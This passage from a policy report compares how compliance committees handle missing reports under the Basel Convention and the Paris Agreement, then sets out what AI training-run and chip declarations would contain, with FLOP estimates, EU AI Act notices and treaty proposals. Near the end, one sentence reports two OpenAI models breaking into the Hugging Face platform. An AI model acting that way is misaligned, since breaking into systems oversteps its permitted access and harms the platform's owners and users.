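| Central African Republic | Complete report on time for 2014, then a new case about itself in June 2017 |
| Cabo Verde, Eritrea, Oman | Cases resolved by 2019 |
| Bhutan | Case still before the committee in 2016, but no longer on the current list |
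| Liberia | Case still open in December 2020, but no longer on the current list |
| Swaziland | Not on the current list |
| Togo | Brought a case about itself in June 2016, on which the committee was still taking decisions in 2024 |

Bhutan's case took years. The Basel Convention's *Submission regarding Bhutan* shows that it was on the agenda of the committee's eleventh meeting, and the convention's records include two further documents on it from the twelfth, almost four years after the grant. The second cases for Togo and the Central African Republic do not necessarily mean that their reporting lapsed again, because a country also had to bring a case about itself to enter a programme that helped governments draft waste laws.

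In 2017 the Parties said the fund had enabled three of the seven countries helped so far to return to compliance with the reporting duty. This is evidence that aid can help a country deliver reports it owes, but not that the country kept reporting after the funding ended. Some cases also ended without grants. The committee had resolved those of Libya and Turkmenistan by 2019, and neither country is among the fund's recipients.

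Guinea-Bissau is the best evidence of lasting improvement, because it met the full standard two years in a row when more than nine in ten Parties failed to meet it in either year, but two years is a short period. Neither Bhutan nor Togo appears among the Parties with complete and punctual reports for 2014 or 2015, although they may have filed late or with gaps. Two of the nine recipients met the standard for 2014 and one did for 2015. Both shares are a little above the rates for all Parties, but one report more or less would change the comparison, and some recipients may not have received their money before the reports were due. A proper test would follow each recipient for several years before and after its grant and compare it with similar countries that received no grant.

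Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland all paid into the fund, but none filed a complete report on time for 2014 or 2015. Japan and Switzerland are wealthy, so lack of money cannot be the main reason there. They may have thought a late or incomplete report did not matter, or some of the data may be hard for any government to collect.

The Montreal record also suggests that administrative weakness only partly explains non-reporting. The Comoros and Djibouti have had reporting problems under both treaties, as we would expect if weak offices struggle with every treaty. But Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which filed its 2024 ozone data early, has had a Basel case since March 2019. A government may do better under Montreal because it has fewer substances to count, because the Multilateral Fund's money continues from year to year, or because that money depends partly on the data. We can't test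 any of these explanations with the result of a single $50,000 grant.

### Illegal shipments

No illegal shipment is known to have reached the committee as an individual case. The secretariat has no power to bring one, no Party has ever brought a case against another, and the committee cannot open a case itself. The remaining route is for a Party to report itself, which only three countries have done on any subject. The committee hears individual cases in private unless it and the Party concerned agree otherwise, according to the Basel Convention's *Information for Participants*. Outsiders therefore learn little beyond the decisions.

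In August 2006 a contractor dumped toxic waste from the tanker *Probo Koala* around Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire. The committee was already operating, and the Basel Convention's *Decisions* includes one on Côte d'Ivoire from the Parties' meeting that year. But nobody brought the committee a case about the incident, and it had no cases at all for at least another 18 months.

The committee instead studies illegal traffic as a general problem. In 2013 the Parties set up ENFORCE, a network that trains customs officers and other enforcement staff. They later asked the committee to estimate how many cases there were, what wastes they involved and how governments dealt with them. For 2020–21 the committee could use information from bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization. The two later estimates, which the committee considered in 2024 and 2026, are based on table 9 of the national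 reports, where governments list the illegal shipments they know about.

This method misses shipments that customs officers never found and those that a government found but left out of table 9. Parties that file no report contribute no data, and in June 2018 more than two in five had still not reported for 2015. A country that searches containers thoroughly will also report more illegal traffic than one that hardly looks. The Parties are considering changes to the table, and the Basel Convention's *Follow up to COP-17* invited comments on them by September 2025.

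Comparing reports could uncover some of what they leave out. According to the Basel Convention website, the secretariat used European Union money to check two tables in the 2020 and 2021 reports for disagreements between Parties' information. Suppose Veldia reports sending 500 tonnes of used batteries to a neighbour that reports receiving 300. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could different definitions of hazardous waste or a shipment that left in one year and arrived in the next. If the neighbour files no report, nobody can make the comparison. If the batteries left Veldia labelled as second-hand goods, they may be in neither report.

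Non-reporting therefore leaves more unknown under Basel than under Montreal, where most missing reports eventually arrived and the secretariat could check them against a limit. The committee's record contains no evidence that governments withhold waste reports to conceal illegal shipments, but it would look much the same if some did.

### The programme for 2026–27

In 2025 the Parties gave the committee the new task of reviewing the progress of Parties that received help with reporting, in addition to classifying reports for 2022 and 2023 and proposing new targets, according to the Basel Convention website. The reporting programme for 2022–23 had asked only for a dialogue with the organisations that provide the help, according to the website, as did the 2024–25 programme. The secretariat prepared a first review for the committee's June 2026 meeting. The committee is also checking whether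 countries' official contacts have working email addresses.

The committee considered a record number of cases at its June meeting, according to the BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees of the Global Chemicals* (2026), a press release from the secretariat Basel shares with two chemicals treaties. The committee dealt directly with eleven Parties about reporting and national legislation. It planned to finish its general recommendations in October 2026 and the individual cases in February 2027.

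The Parties have been slower to agree on consequences. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) describes the 2025 decision as a mandate for stronger measures against countries in persistent non-compliance. In the work programme's section on reporting, however, the Parties asked the committee only to review what measures might be needed beyond more support or a cautionary statement, and to report back in April 2027. The committee has had a version of this task since 2019, but until 2025 it covered Parties that had missed two or more years of reports, and it now covers only those that have missed at least five.

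## Paris Agreement: does the mandate decide the caseload?

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 209 cases, all about climate plans or reports that governments had failed to supply. The committee's rules guarantee this, because they require it to act on missing documents and give it no power over climate targets. But the rules don't explain why 171 of the 195 Parties had not filed their plans in April 2025, nearly two months after the deadline.

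### What paragraph 22 allows

Under paragraph 22 of its rules, the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) must take up some failures and may take up others only if the Party agrees.

| Failure | What the committee can do | Cases opened, April 2025 to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new climate plan, or no plan in force | Must open a case | 172 |
| A required report on emissions, progress or support is missing | Must open a case | 37 |
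| The Party skips a session in which other governments question it about its progress | Must open a case | 0 |
| A developed country sends no forecast of its climate finance | Must open a case | 0 |
| A report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting guidelines | May examine it, with the Party's consent | 0 |
| A target is too weak, or the Party misses it | Nothing | 0 |

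C2ES notes that a Party can also bring a case about itself. The committee can alert the Parties' annual meeting to a problem that many countries share. In the automatic cases, the rules forbid the committee to consider the content of a plan or report.

Suppose a country files a plan to cut its emissions by 1 percent. The committee has no grounds to open a case, and it would have none if the country promised 40 percent and achieved nothing. If the country files no plan, the committee must open a case. If the country's emissions inventory leaves out a third of its emissions, the committee can take up the problem only if outside reviewers notice it, the committee judges it significant and persistent, and the country agrees to discuss it.

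Even the automatic rules needed some interpretation. The Agreement requires each Party to "maintain" a plan, which the committee took to mean having a plan in the public registry that covers the present date. One Party failed that test in March 2026 but had filed a new plan by July. Members disagreed about what makes a new plan "successive", according to PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Some thought it must run to a later date than the old plan, while others thought it could go beyond the old plan in some other way. They agreed that a new plan had to take account of the first global stocktake, the Agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress, so it could not date from before December 2023. An official can check the date in the registry without judging the plan itself.

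An automatic trigger works best when it is obvious who owes a document and by when. Two of the automatic triggers had produced no cases by July 2026. One covers climate finance forecasts, and members disagree about which countries owe them. Some would rely on whether a Party calls itself developed in its own report, and others on a list annexed to the 1992 climate convention. The other covers the questioning sessions, which take Parties in batches. Only 49 had taken part by then, so a country that has not attended may be waiting its turn. Basel's Parties had a similar difficulty with notices of import bans.

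### Why 208 cases did not mean 208 Parties

Governments had to file their first transparency reports by 31 December 2024 and their new climate plans by 10 February 2025. A transparency report contains an emissions inventory and information about progress towards the current plan. Developed countries must also report the support they give to others. The committee counted the missing documents at each meeting.

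| End of meeting | Parties without a new plan | Parties missing one or more required reports | Plans received since the last meeting | Parties that completed their reports since the last meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | 37 | | |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 33 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 28 | 33 | 5 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 13 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 | 10 | 1 |

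The number of Parties fell from 195 to 194 when the United States left the Agreement in January 2026. By 18 November 2026, 167 Parties had filed a new plan, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate conference. That would leave 27 without one.

In April 2025 the committee opened 171 cases about plans and 37 about reports. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), a news article, gives the total as 208 cases, which people sometimes misquote as 208 Parties. The Agreement had only 195 Parties, so at least 13 must have been on both lists, and the number of Parties with a case was between 171 and 195.

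The figure of 37 also combines overlapping groups. Thirty Parties had sent no emissions inventory, 33 had sent no information on their progress, and two developed countries had not reported on support. Only the 30 missing inventories could hide past emissions, and they account for about one in seven of the 208 cases.

The committee did not open cases for six Parties whose plans arrived after the deadline but before its April meeting ended, or for 11 whose reports arrived in the same period. Adding those 11 to the 37 gives 48 late Parties out of the 120 that had to report, or 40 percent, compared with about 11 percent under the Montreal Protocol. The comparison favours Montreal because its Parties have had decades of practice, while these were the first reports under the Paris system.

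The committee's figures imply that 18 Parties submitted their plans by the deadline. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13, but her article came out on the day of the deadline and may have missed some plans submitted later that day.

The Basel record shows how much the trigger matters. The Basel secretariat had brought only 13 cases by October 2018, but under a rule like the one in Paris, all 81 Parties that still owed a 2015 report in June 2018 would have become cases. This strongly supports the institutional explanation. We also can't use the Paris caseload to learn whether countries miss reports more often than targets, because the committee would have recorded no missed targets even if every country had missed its target.

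### Letters, consultations and a guide

After its April 2025 meeting, the committee wrote to every Party with a missing document and asked for an explanation by 22 September. It said it could not change the treaty's deadlines but was willing to discuss more time to reply. By July, 23 Parties had replied about their plans and six about their reports. By early October, replies had arrived on behalf of another 63 Parties about plans and another seven about reports.

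Four Parties asked to speak to the committee, which met them online that autumn because it had no money for in-person meetings. Representatives of funding and training bodies joined when the Party wanted them, according to PAICC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025). The committee offered to help these Parties get prompt answers from the funding bodies. By March 2026, one of the four had filed its plan. Another Party had asked for a meeting but never confirmed that it would attend.

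The committee also had the secretariat write a guide to the money and expertise available for preparing plans and reports. The secretariat began listing these resources in mid-2025, and in July 2026 the committee approved the guide, subject to final comments. By then most of the late Parties had filed, so the guide will mainly help with later rounds.

The rules allow somewhat stronger steps, such as recommending an action plan or publishing a finding of fact. Fifteen months after opening the cases, members were still considering how to use these measures.

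### The reasons governments gave

Many of the explanations were about capacity. Some governments lacked a working inventory system, data for parts of the economy, or people who could model future emissions. Others had trouble hiring staff or coordinating ministries. Several complaints were that the organisations supposed to help had paid late, failed to answer or changed their rules. Governments also mentioned elections, reorganisations, long approval procedures, political instability and armed conflict.

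This list fits the managerial explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a government is unlikely to tell a compliance committee that it delayed for tactical reasons. In an Associated Press report on the day of the deadline, Borenstein (2025) quoted Niklas Höhne of Climate Action Tracker, which rates national climate policies. Höhne expected India to submit its target only after the other major emitters had. If that was India's plan, training and money would not have made it file sooner.

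Weak administration also cannot explain the delay in the European Union, which had not filed by early October 2025, according to E3G's *NDCs*. It had announced only a target range, a cut of 66.25 to 72.5 percent, because its member states had not agreed on a single figure. This delay is closer to the "lengthy internal approval" on the committee's list, but it came from a political disagreement among governments that had plenty of experts.

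The committee published the reasons in one list without naming the Parties that gave them, so outsiders cannot check whether the Parties that cited a lack of money were poor, or whether they filed once they received funding.

### Did the letters bring in the documents?

PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) records that the secretariat's legal director, Christine Adam, told the March 2026 meeting that the committee had helped to resolve 50 cases during 2025. But the committee closes a case as soon as the missing document arrives, whatever the reason, so a closed case is not evidence that a letter from the committee prompted the submission.

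The timing suggests that other pressures mattered more. Only eight plans arrived in the three and a half months after the April meeting, when the first letters went out. Filing sped up as the November 2025 climate conference in Brazil approached. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, had said that the real deadline was September, when his office would add up the plans. The committee had asked for replies by 22 September, so the effect of its letters cannot be separated from that of Stiell's deadline.

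The European Union files one plan for itself and its 27 member states, each of which is also a Party. That plan accounts for more than a third of the 75 counted between October and March. When the EU filed it just before the Brazil conference, the committee could close 28 cases at once.

Earlier rounds of plans also arrived in waves. IIED's *Countries missing deadlines to submit climate plans more than half the time* counted 73 countries that met the deadline at the end of 2020. Another 38 met a second deadline in 2021 and 30 met a third, making 141 before that November's climate conference. In the current round, 139 Parties had filed by March 2026, more than 13 months after the deadline. The many letters in 2025 therefore did not make this round noticeably faster than the last one. The comparison is rough, because many governments in 2020 only had to update an existing plan.

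The transparency reports allow a better comparison. The least developed countries and small island states, 75 Parties in all, may submit these at their own discretion, so the committee opened no cases against them over the reports. Fourteen had filed by April 2025 and 28 by July 2026, so 23 percent of those without a report in April 2025 filed one in the next 15 months. Of the 37 Parties with a case, 23 (62 percent) supplied everything that was missing. The letters may explain part of this difference, but so may the legal duty itself and the fact that the countries without a case are generally poorer. Both groups were most active between October 2025 and March 2026, which again suggests that the calendar of UN conferences had some influence.

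### Twelve Parties that never replied

In October 2025, more than 45 Parties had sent the committee no explanation. By March 2026 the number had fallen to 28, mostly because some of these Parties had filed their documents. Only one Party had replied about its plan since October, and two about their reports.

The committee then became more insistent. It wrote to each of the 28 individually, asking for information or a meeting and reminding them that it was required to take "appropriate measures". The published report of the March meeting mentioned that members had discussed whether to name the Parties that stayed silent. By July, 16 Parties had replied about their plans and three about their reports, according to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). This is the best sign that the committee can influence governments, but it mostly obtained correspondence. Only ten plans and one Party's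 reports arrived in the same period. It is unclear whether the individual letters or the prospect of publicity prompted the replies.

Twelve Parties had still neither submitted everything required nor replied to the committee. Members could not agree in March or in July on whether to name them, and the published reports record only that views diverged. A member opposed to naming could point out that the committee is supposed to be non-adversarial and to consider each country's circumstances. A government at war, for example, may not be reading the committee's letters. The argument for naming is that a Party that ignores every letter currently fares no worse than one that explains itself.

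Naming the Parties would reveal less than the dispute suggests, because the registry of plans is public and anyone can work out which 45 had no new plan in July. *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (Changemakr Asia, 2026) reports that one of them, Oman, filed soon after the meeting. Only the names of the governments that ignored the letters are secret. Still, governments seem to care about being named, since the Comoros asked to be taken off the Montreal Protocol's annual list of non-reporters.

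In July the committee invited the 12 to a consultation at its next meeting and postponed deciding whether to name them until then, since the decision would depend on how they responded. PAICC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) scheduled that meeting for 1–4 September 2026, along with a draft of the annual report, where their names could appear.

Governments themselves could have put some pressure on late Parties at COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya. The draft of its main decision praised the 167 Parties with new plans and urged the others, without naming them, to file theirs. The draft collapsed in a dispute over whether to mention moving away from fossil fuels (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

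### Why nobody had defined a serious inconsistency

Faulty data led to most of Kyoto's cases and take up much of the Montreal committee's time. The Paris committee had not examined any Party's faulty report by July 2026, because it had not yet decided what counts as a significant and persistent inconsistency.

One reason is that the evidence arrived slowly. The committee must base its judgement on expert reviewers' recommendations and any written comments from the Party. Only three Parties had been reviewed by July 2025. The committee had 11 final review reports in October 2025, 28 in March 2026 and 43 in July 2026. It has warned that the reviews need enough funding, since many Parties are still waiting for their first review and the second round of transparency reports is due on 31 December 2026.

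Early in 2026 the committee tried working from examples. The secretariat distributed 24 review reports at random among members and alternates, with a draft tool for analysing them. The members concluded that they needed written criteria and a better understanding of the reviews. They held a training session in June, and the co-chairs discussed possible criteria with the lead reviewers. In July the secretariat demonstrated a database of the problems reviewers had found, and several members volunteered to work on criteria before the September meeting.

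The word "persistent" is especially hard to apply. Suppose reviewers find that Veldia has left out methane from its landfills, which makes up 8 percent of its emissions. Committee members might agree that the gap is significant, but Veldia has filed only one report under the new system, so nobody can say whether it will repeat the omission. In March the committee said it would help if reviewers listed earlier recommendations that a Party had not acted on. For most countries, reviewers can do that only after examining the second reports.

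Even with good criteria, the committee will need the Party's consent to examine an inconsistency. Under Kyoto, reviewers could have replaced Veldia's landfill figure with their own. Under the Paris Agreement, Veldia could decline to discuss its landfills, and the committee could not then examine the matter as an inconsistency. The reviewers' findings would still be public.

### For and against the narrow mandate

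The main defence of the Paris mandate is that governments would not have accepted a stronger one. Many still guard their freedom to choose their own targets. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that at the Antalya conference, China, India, the African Group and the Arab Group resisted attempts to prescribe what future plans should contain. The European Union, Britain and several other rich countries wanted quantifiable, comparable plans, as did the small island states and the least developed countries. The conference did not reach agreement.

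Without such guidance, a committee would struggle to judge some targets even if it had the power. In 2025 China announced a cut of 7 to 10 percent below its peak emissions but did not disclose the peak year, so anyone converting the target into tonnes must first choose a year.

There is also a legal argument against declaring a country in breach for missing its target. The Agreement requires a Party to take measures aimed at achieving its plan, but does not require it to succeed. A committee that made such a declaration would be enforcing a duty that governments deliberately left out.

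The automatic rule also has the advantage of treating countries alike. The committee opened cases against 171 Parties at one meeting without any member having to accuse a powerful government. Under Basel, by contrast, the secretariat has to choose which non-reporters to pursue.

Critics can reply that the mandate rewards the wrong behaviour. The committee automatically opens a case when a government files nothing, but it needs the government's agreement to open one over a poor report. The easiest way to end a case is to send a document of any quality. The committee came closest to looking at content in 2025, when some Parties sent documents related to their plans without calling them plans. It advised the secretariat to ask each Party whether the document was a new plan. No evidence shows that governments are filing empty documents to close their cases, but the committee's records could not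 show it if they were.

The mandate also makes no country answerable for the overall result. UNFCCC's November 2026 draft put expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, while the Agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C. Expert reviewers examine each country's progress and other governments ask it questions, but neither can tell a country that its share of the effort is too small.

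The defence is more convincing for targets than for data. Governments never agreed on how much each of them should cut, so a committee would have no standard for judging whether a target is adequate. But they did agree on detailed guidelines for measuring emissions, and reviewers already check every report against them. Letting a Party veto further discussion of its errors shields those errors without protecting its freedom to set its own target. It also makes other countries' targets harder to trust, because governments are more willing to cut emissions when they can see others doing so.

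Governments have asked the committee to review its rules and recommend changes for their meeting in November 2027. The governments that wrote the consent requirement will have to agree to any change.

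## What AI declarations of training runs and computing power would contain

No treaty yet requires governments to declare their AI training runs or chips, but draft agreements and a few domestic laws show what such declarations would contain. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its declaration would state how much computing it takes, when and where it happens, who is responsible and what the model is for. A declaration of computing power would list the AI chips a state or company owns or controls, with their type, number, location, owner and any transfers.

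The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), proposes a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use operations as a substitute.

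Inspectors need the site and dates to know where and when to go. The purpose matters because an agreement may exempt some work. The MIRI draft, for example, allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The hardware entry has to be specific to be useful. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their language models, gives credit only for stating the type and amount of hardware used for the particular model, not for naming the chips a company generally uses.

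### Estimating the operations

Developers can estimate a run's total from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose a developer in Veldia trains a model on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At full speed the chips would perform

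5,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 trillion ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips never run at full speed for two months, so the developer has to measure or assume a utilisation rate. That rate can determine whether the declared total exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated operations | Above the EU threshold? |
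| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 39 percent. Real estimates can differ by more than this. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the same formula to its own training. Its estimate for the larger model used utilisation figures measured while training a smaller one, and was about 2.2 times the estimate from a uniform 30 percent. The report calls 30 percent a conservative assumption, but assuming a lower utilisation reduces the compute estimate and makes a run less likely to cross a regulator's threshold.

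The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent error margin, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. If the Veldian developer assumes 30 percent utilisation and the true figure is 40, its estimate is 25 percent too low. The error is within the margin, but the estimate puts the run below the threshold when it is actually above it.

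A developer can avoid the problem if its run is small enough. *Thomson* shows that training its larger model would have taken fewer than 10²⁵ operations even at full utilisation, so no assumption about utilisation could change the result. The Veldian run is too large for this argument to apply.

It is also possible to estimate from the model instead of the chips:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

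Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. With 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the Veldian model would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with the hardware estimate at 40 percent. A large gap between the two results would point to a mistake. One likely mistake is entering a model's total parameters when it uses only some of them for each token, since only those active parameters count. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, this mistake makes the estimate four times too high.

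Better measurement would reduce the guesswork. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate utilisation from counters built into Nvidia chips without changing the software that runs on them, although the estimate is unreliable in some conditions.

### What counts as one run

Even an exact count needs a rule about what to include. Suppose the developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text. It uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to have an older model write extra training examples, and 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pretraining alone falls below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above it.

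The EU counts all three stages, since PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the computation that counts. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. Read literally, that definition leaves out the operations used to generate data with the older model, so the same developer could truthfully report 9 × 10²⁴ operations under the MIRI draft and 1.05 × 10²⁵ under the EU rules.

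If a developer turns one pretrained model into two products, each product's compute total correctly includes the pretraining, but adding the totals counts it twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips attach a running count to their results, and notes that avoiding double counting would require fairly detailed tracking.

### Duties already in law

The closest existing equivalent to a declaration of a training run is the notice the EU requires. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that companies should estimate the number of operations before the large pretraining run starts, because they reserve computing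 power in advance. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method.

A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring how much computing power it uses. At 30 percent utilisation, the Veldian run would cross the threshold if the developer extended it from 60 days to 80. The due date for the notice therefore depends on when the company knew or could foresee that the run would cross the threshold, which is harder to establish than whether a report arrived by 30 September.

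The EU notice covers less than a full declaration would. The European Commission (2025) does not include the chips' location or owner among the items it lists for the notice. The duty to notify applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a developer with no plans to offer its model there does not appear to need to file one.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

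The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and apply many of their duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

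New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January and publish a safety framework, and developers of any size above the computing threshold must report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Neither state requires a notice of each training run or a list of chips. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws bind only model developers, not the companies that supply computing power.

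An earlier federal rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, came closer to a full declaration. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on large computing clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the order with other threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty for inference, the running of a finished model.

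### The filing record so far

There is no publicly known case of a late, missing or disputed notice under Article 52. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models concerned, but it does not appear to have done so yet, so outsiders would struggle to spot a missing notice. No violations of the state laws are publicly known either, and two of the three laws are not yet in force.

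Governments, however, have already been late with a different notice under the same Act. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission about their national contact points for market surveillance. Only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites the European Parliament's think tank. The notice is short, but a government has to set up the contact point before it can send the notice. Basel's Parties had similar trouble naming their officials.

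The closest case to a disputed filing concerns an incident rather than a training run. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act's reporting duty covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

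### Treaty proposals that use declarations

Proposed treaties would require much more than these laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five require reports on how computing power is used. Four of those five also provide for audits of declared runs, for example by rerunning the declared work.

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have to report any run above 10²² operations before it started, and supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. An international technical body would examine the report. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing.

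Each government would also have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, a power that none of the four environmental committees has.

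Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today. The treaty's low thresholds would also produce many more declarations than the EU's rule. They calculate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. A university or small company could afford those chips but might have nobody who has filed such reports before.

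Other proposals place the duty on companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the makers, sellers and resellers of the most advanced chips would report transfers to a registry. Each chip could have a digital identifier. Governments could also share aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. The proposal assumes that these companies are fully capable of tracking their sales, whereas many customs offices could not be assumed to have a similar ability to track trade under the Montreal Protocol.

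*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report their output and sales, and inspectors would check the figures against factory logs and customs papers. In Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chip owners and data centre operators would register their chips and update the register after each sale. If sellers and buyers both had to report, an inspector could match their records, as the Ozone Secretariat does with exports and imports.

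The first register would be the hardest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Outside estimates could therefore provide a much better check on declared ownership than on declared location. An old cluster left out of the register could also stay hidden, because tracking new chips from the factory would not reveal it.

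### How honest mistakes could arise

Some mistakes would come from the definition of a cluster. Suppose three Veldian companies each keep a server with eight H100s in the same rented building. The MIRI draft treats the three servers as one cluster, so Veldia must declare all 24 chips. But each company owns only eight and may think the rules do not apply to it.

Rented chips can easily be counted twice or left out. If a cloud company owns 4,000 chips and rents 1,500 of them to a developer, Veldia's register will show 5,500 chips if both companies list the rented ones and 2,500 if neither does. Separate entries for the owner, the operator and the user would prevent most such errors.

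Renting computing power abroad also complicates declarations of training runs. The MIRI draft requires each government to report runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. If a Veldian company trains a model in a neighbouring country, both governments might report the run, or each might expect the other to. Responsibility can also be unclear within one country. California's law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a company and its contractor might both have to file.

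The table gives examples for each item, none of which requires any intent to conceal.

| Declared item | Late | Missing | Honestly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | The developer extends a run and recalculates weeks later | A low estimate makes a notice seem unnecessary | The developer assumes the wrong utilisation |
| Dates | Training starts early, before the notice arrives | The developer restarts a failed run without filing again | The form gives the planned end date, but training continued |
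| Location of the run | The cloud company assigns a site at the last minute | The cloud company never tells the developer which site it used | The run used two sites and the form names one |
| Developer | Two partners take weeks to agree who should file | Each partner expects the other to file | The form names the contractor, not the company that ordered the model |
| Purpose | The developer chooses a use after training begins | A laboratory thinks research runs are exempt | A medical model later becomes a general assistant |
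| Chip type | The owner waits for officials to classify a new chip | The owner does not regard repurposed graphics chips as AI chips | A clerk picks a similar model with a different peak speed |
| Number of chips | A stock count overruns the 90-day deadline | Each company leaves rented chips to the other | A clerk counts eight-chip servers as single chips |
| Site of the chips | The owner updates the register after a move | Small owners do not know that they share a building | The form gives the head office's address |
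| Owner | A sale closes before the register changes | A leasing company does not know that it must file | The form names the renter |
| Transfers | An emergency move comes before the notice | A move between two nearby buildings seems too minor to report | The sender and receiver record different quantities |

Under a threshold rule, a developer that underestimates the number of operations in a training run may file no notice instead of an inaccurate one. A missing notice could mean that the developer stayed below the threshold, miscalculated or ignored the duty, so it is as ambiguous as a missing notice of an import ban under the Basel Convention.

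## Would a missing or wrong AI declaration mean the same thing?

Suppose an AI agreement is in force and a country has not submitted its quarterly chip figures. Under the Montreal Protocol, the best guess would be administrative delay, since most missing reports showed consumption within the limits once they arrived. But a government hiding a training run would have a strong reason to withhold its figures, and nobody could tell from the missing report alone whether the cause was delay or concealment.

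### Three views of a faulty declaration

One view is that most faults in AI declarations would be clerical, so an agreement could use the same reminders and grants as environmental treaties. No leading AI proposal seems to rely on this view alone, but it follows from the managerial explanation, and some evidence supports it. Honest mistakes are easy to make when declaring rented chips or estimating utilisation, and most EU governments were late in naming their contact points under the AI Act, although they had nothing to gain from concealing them.

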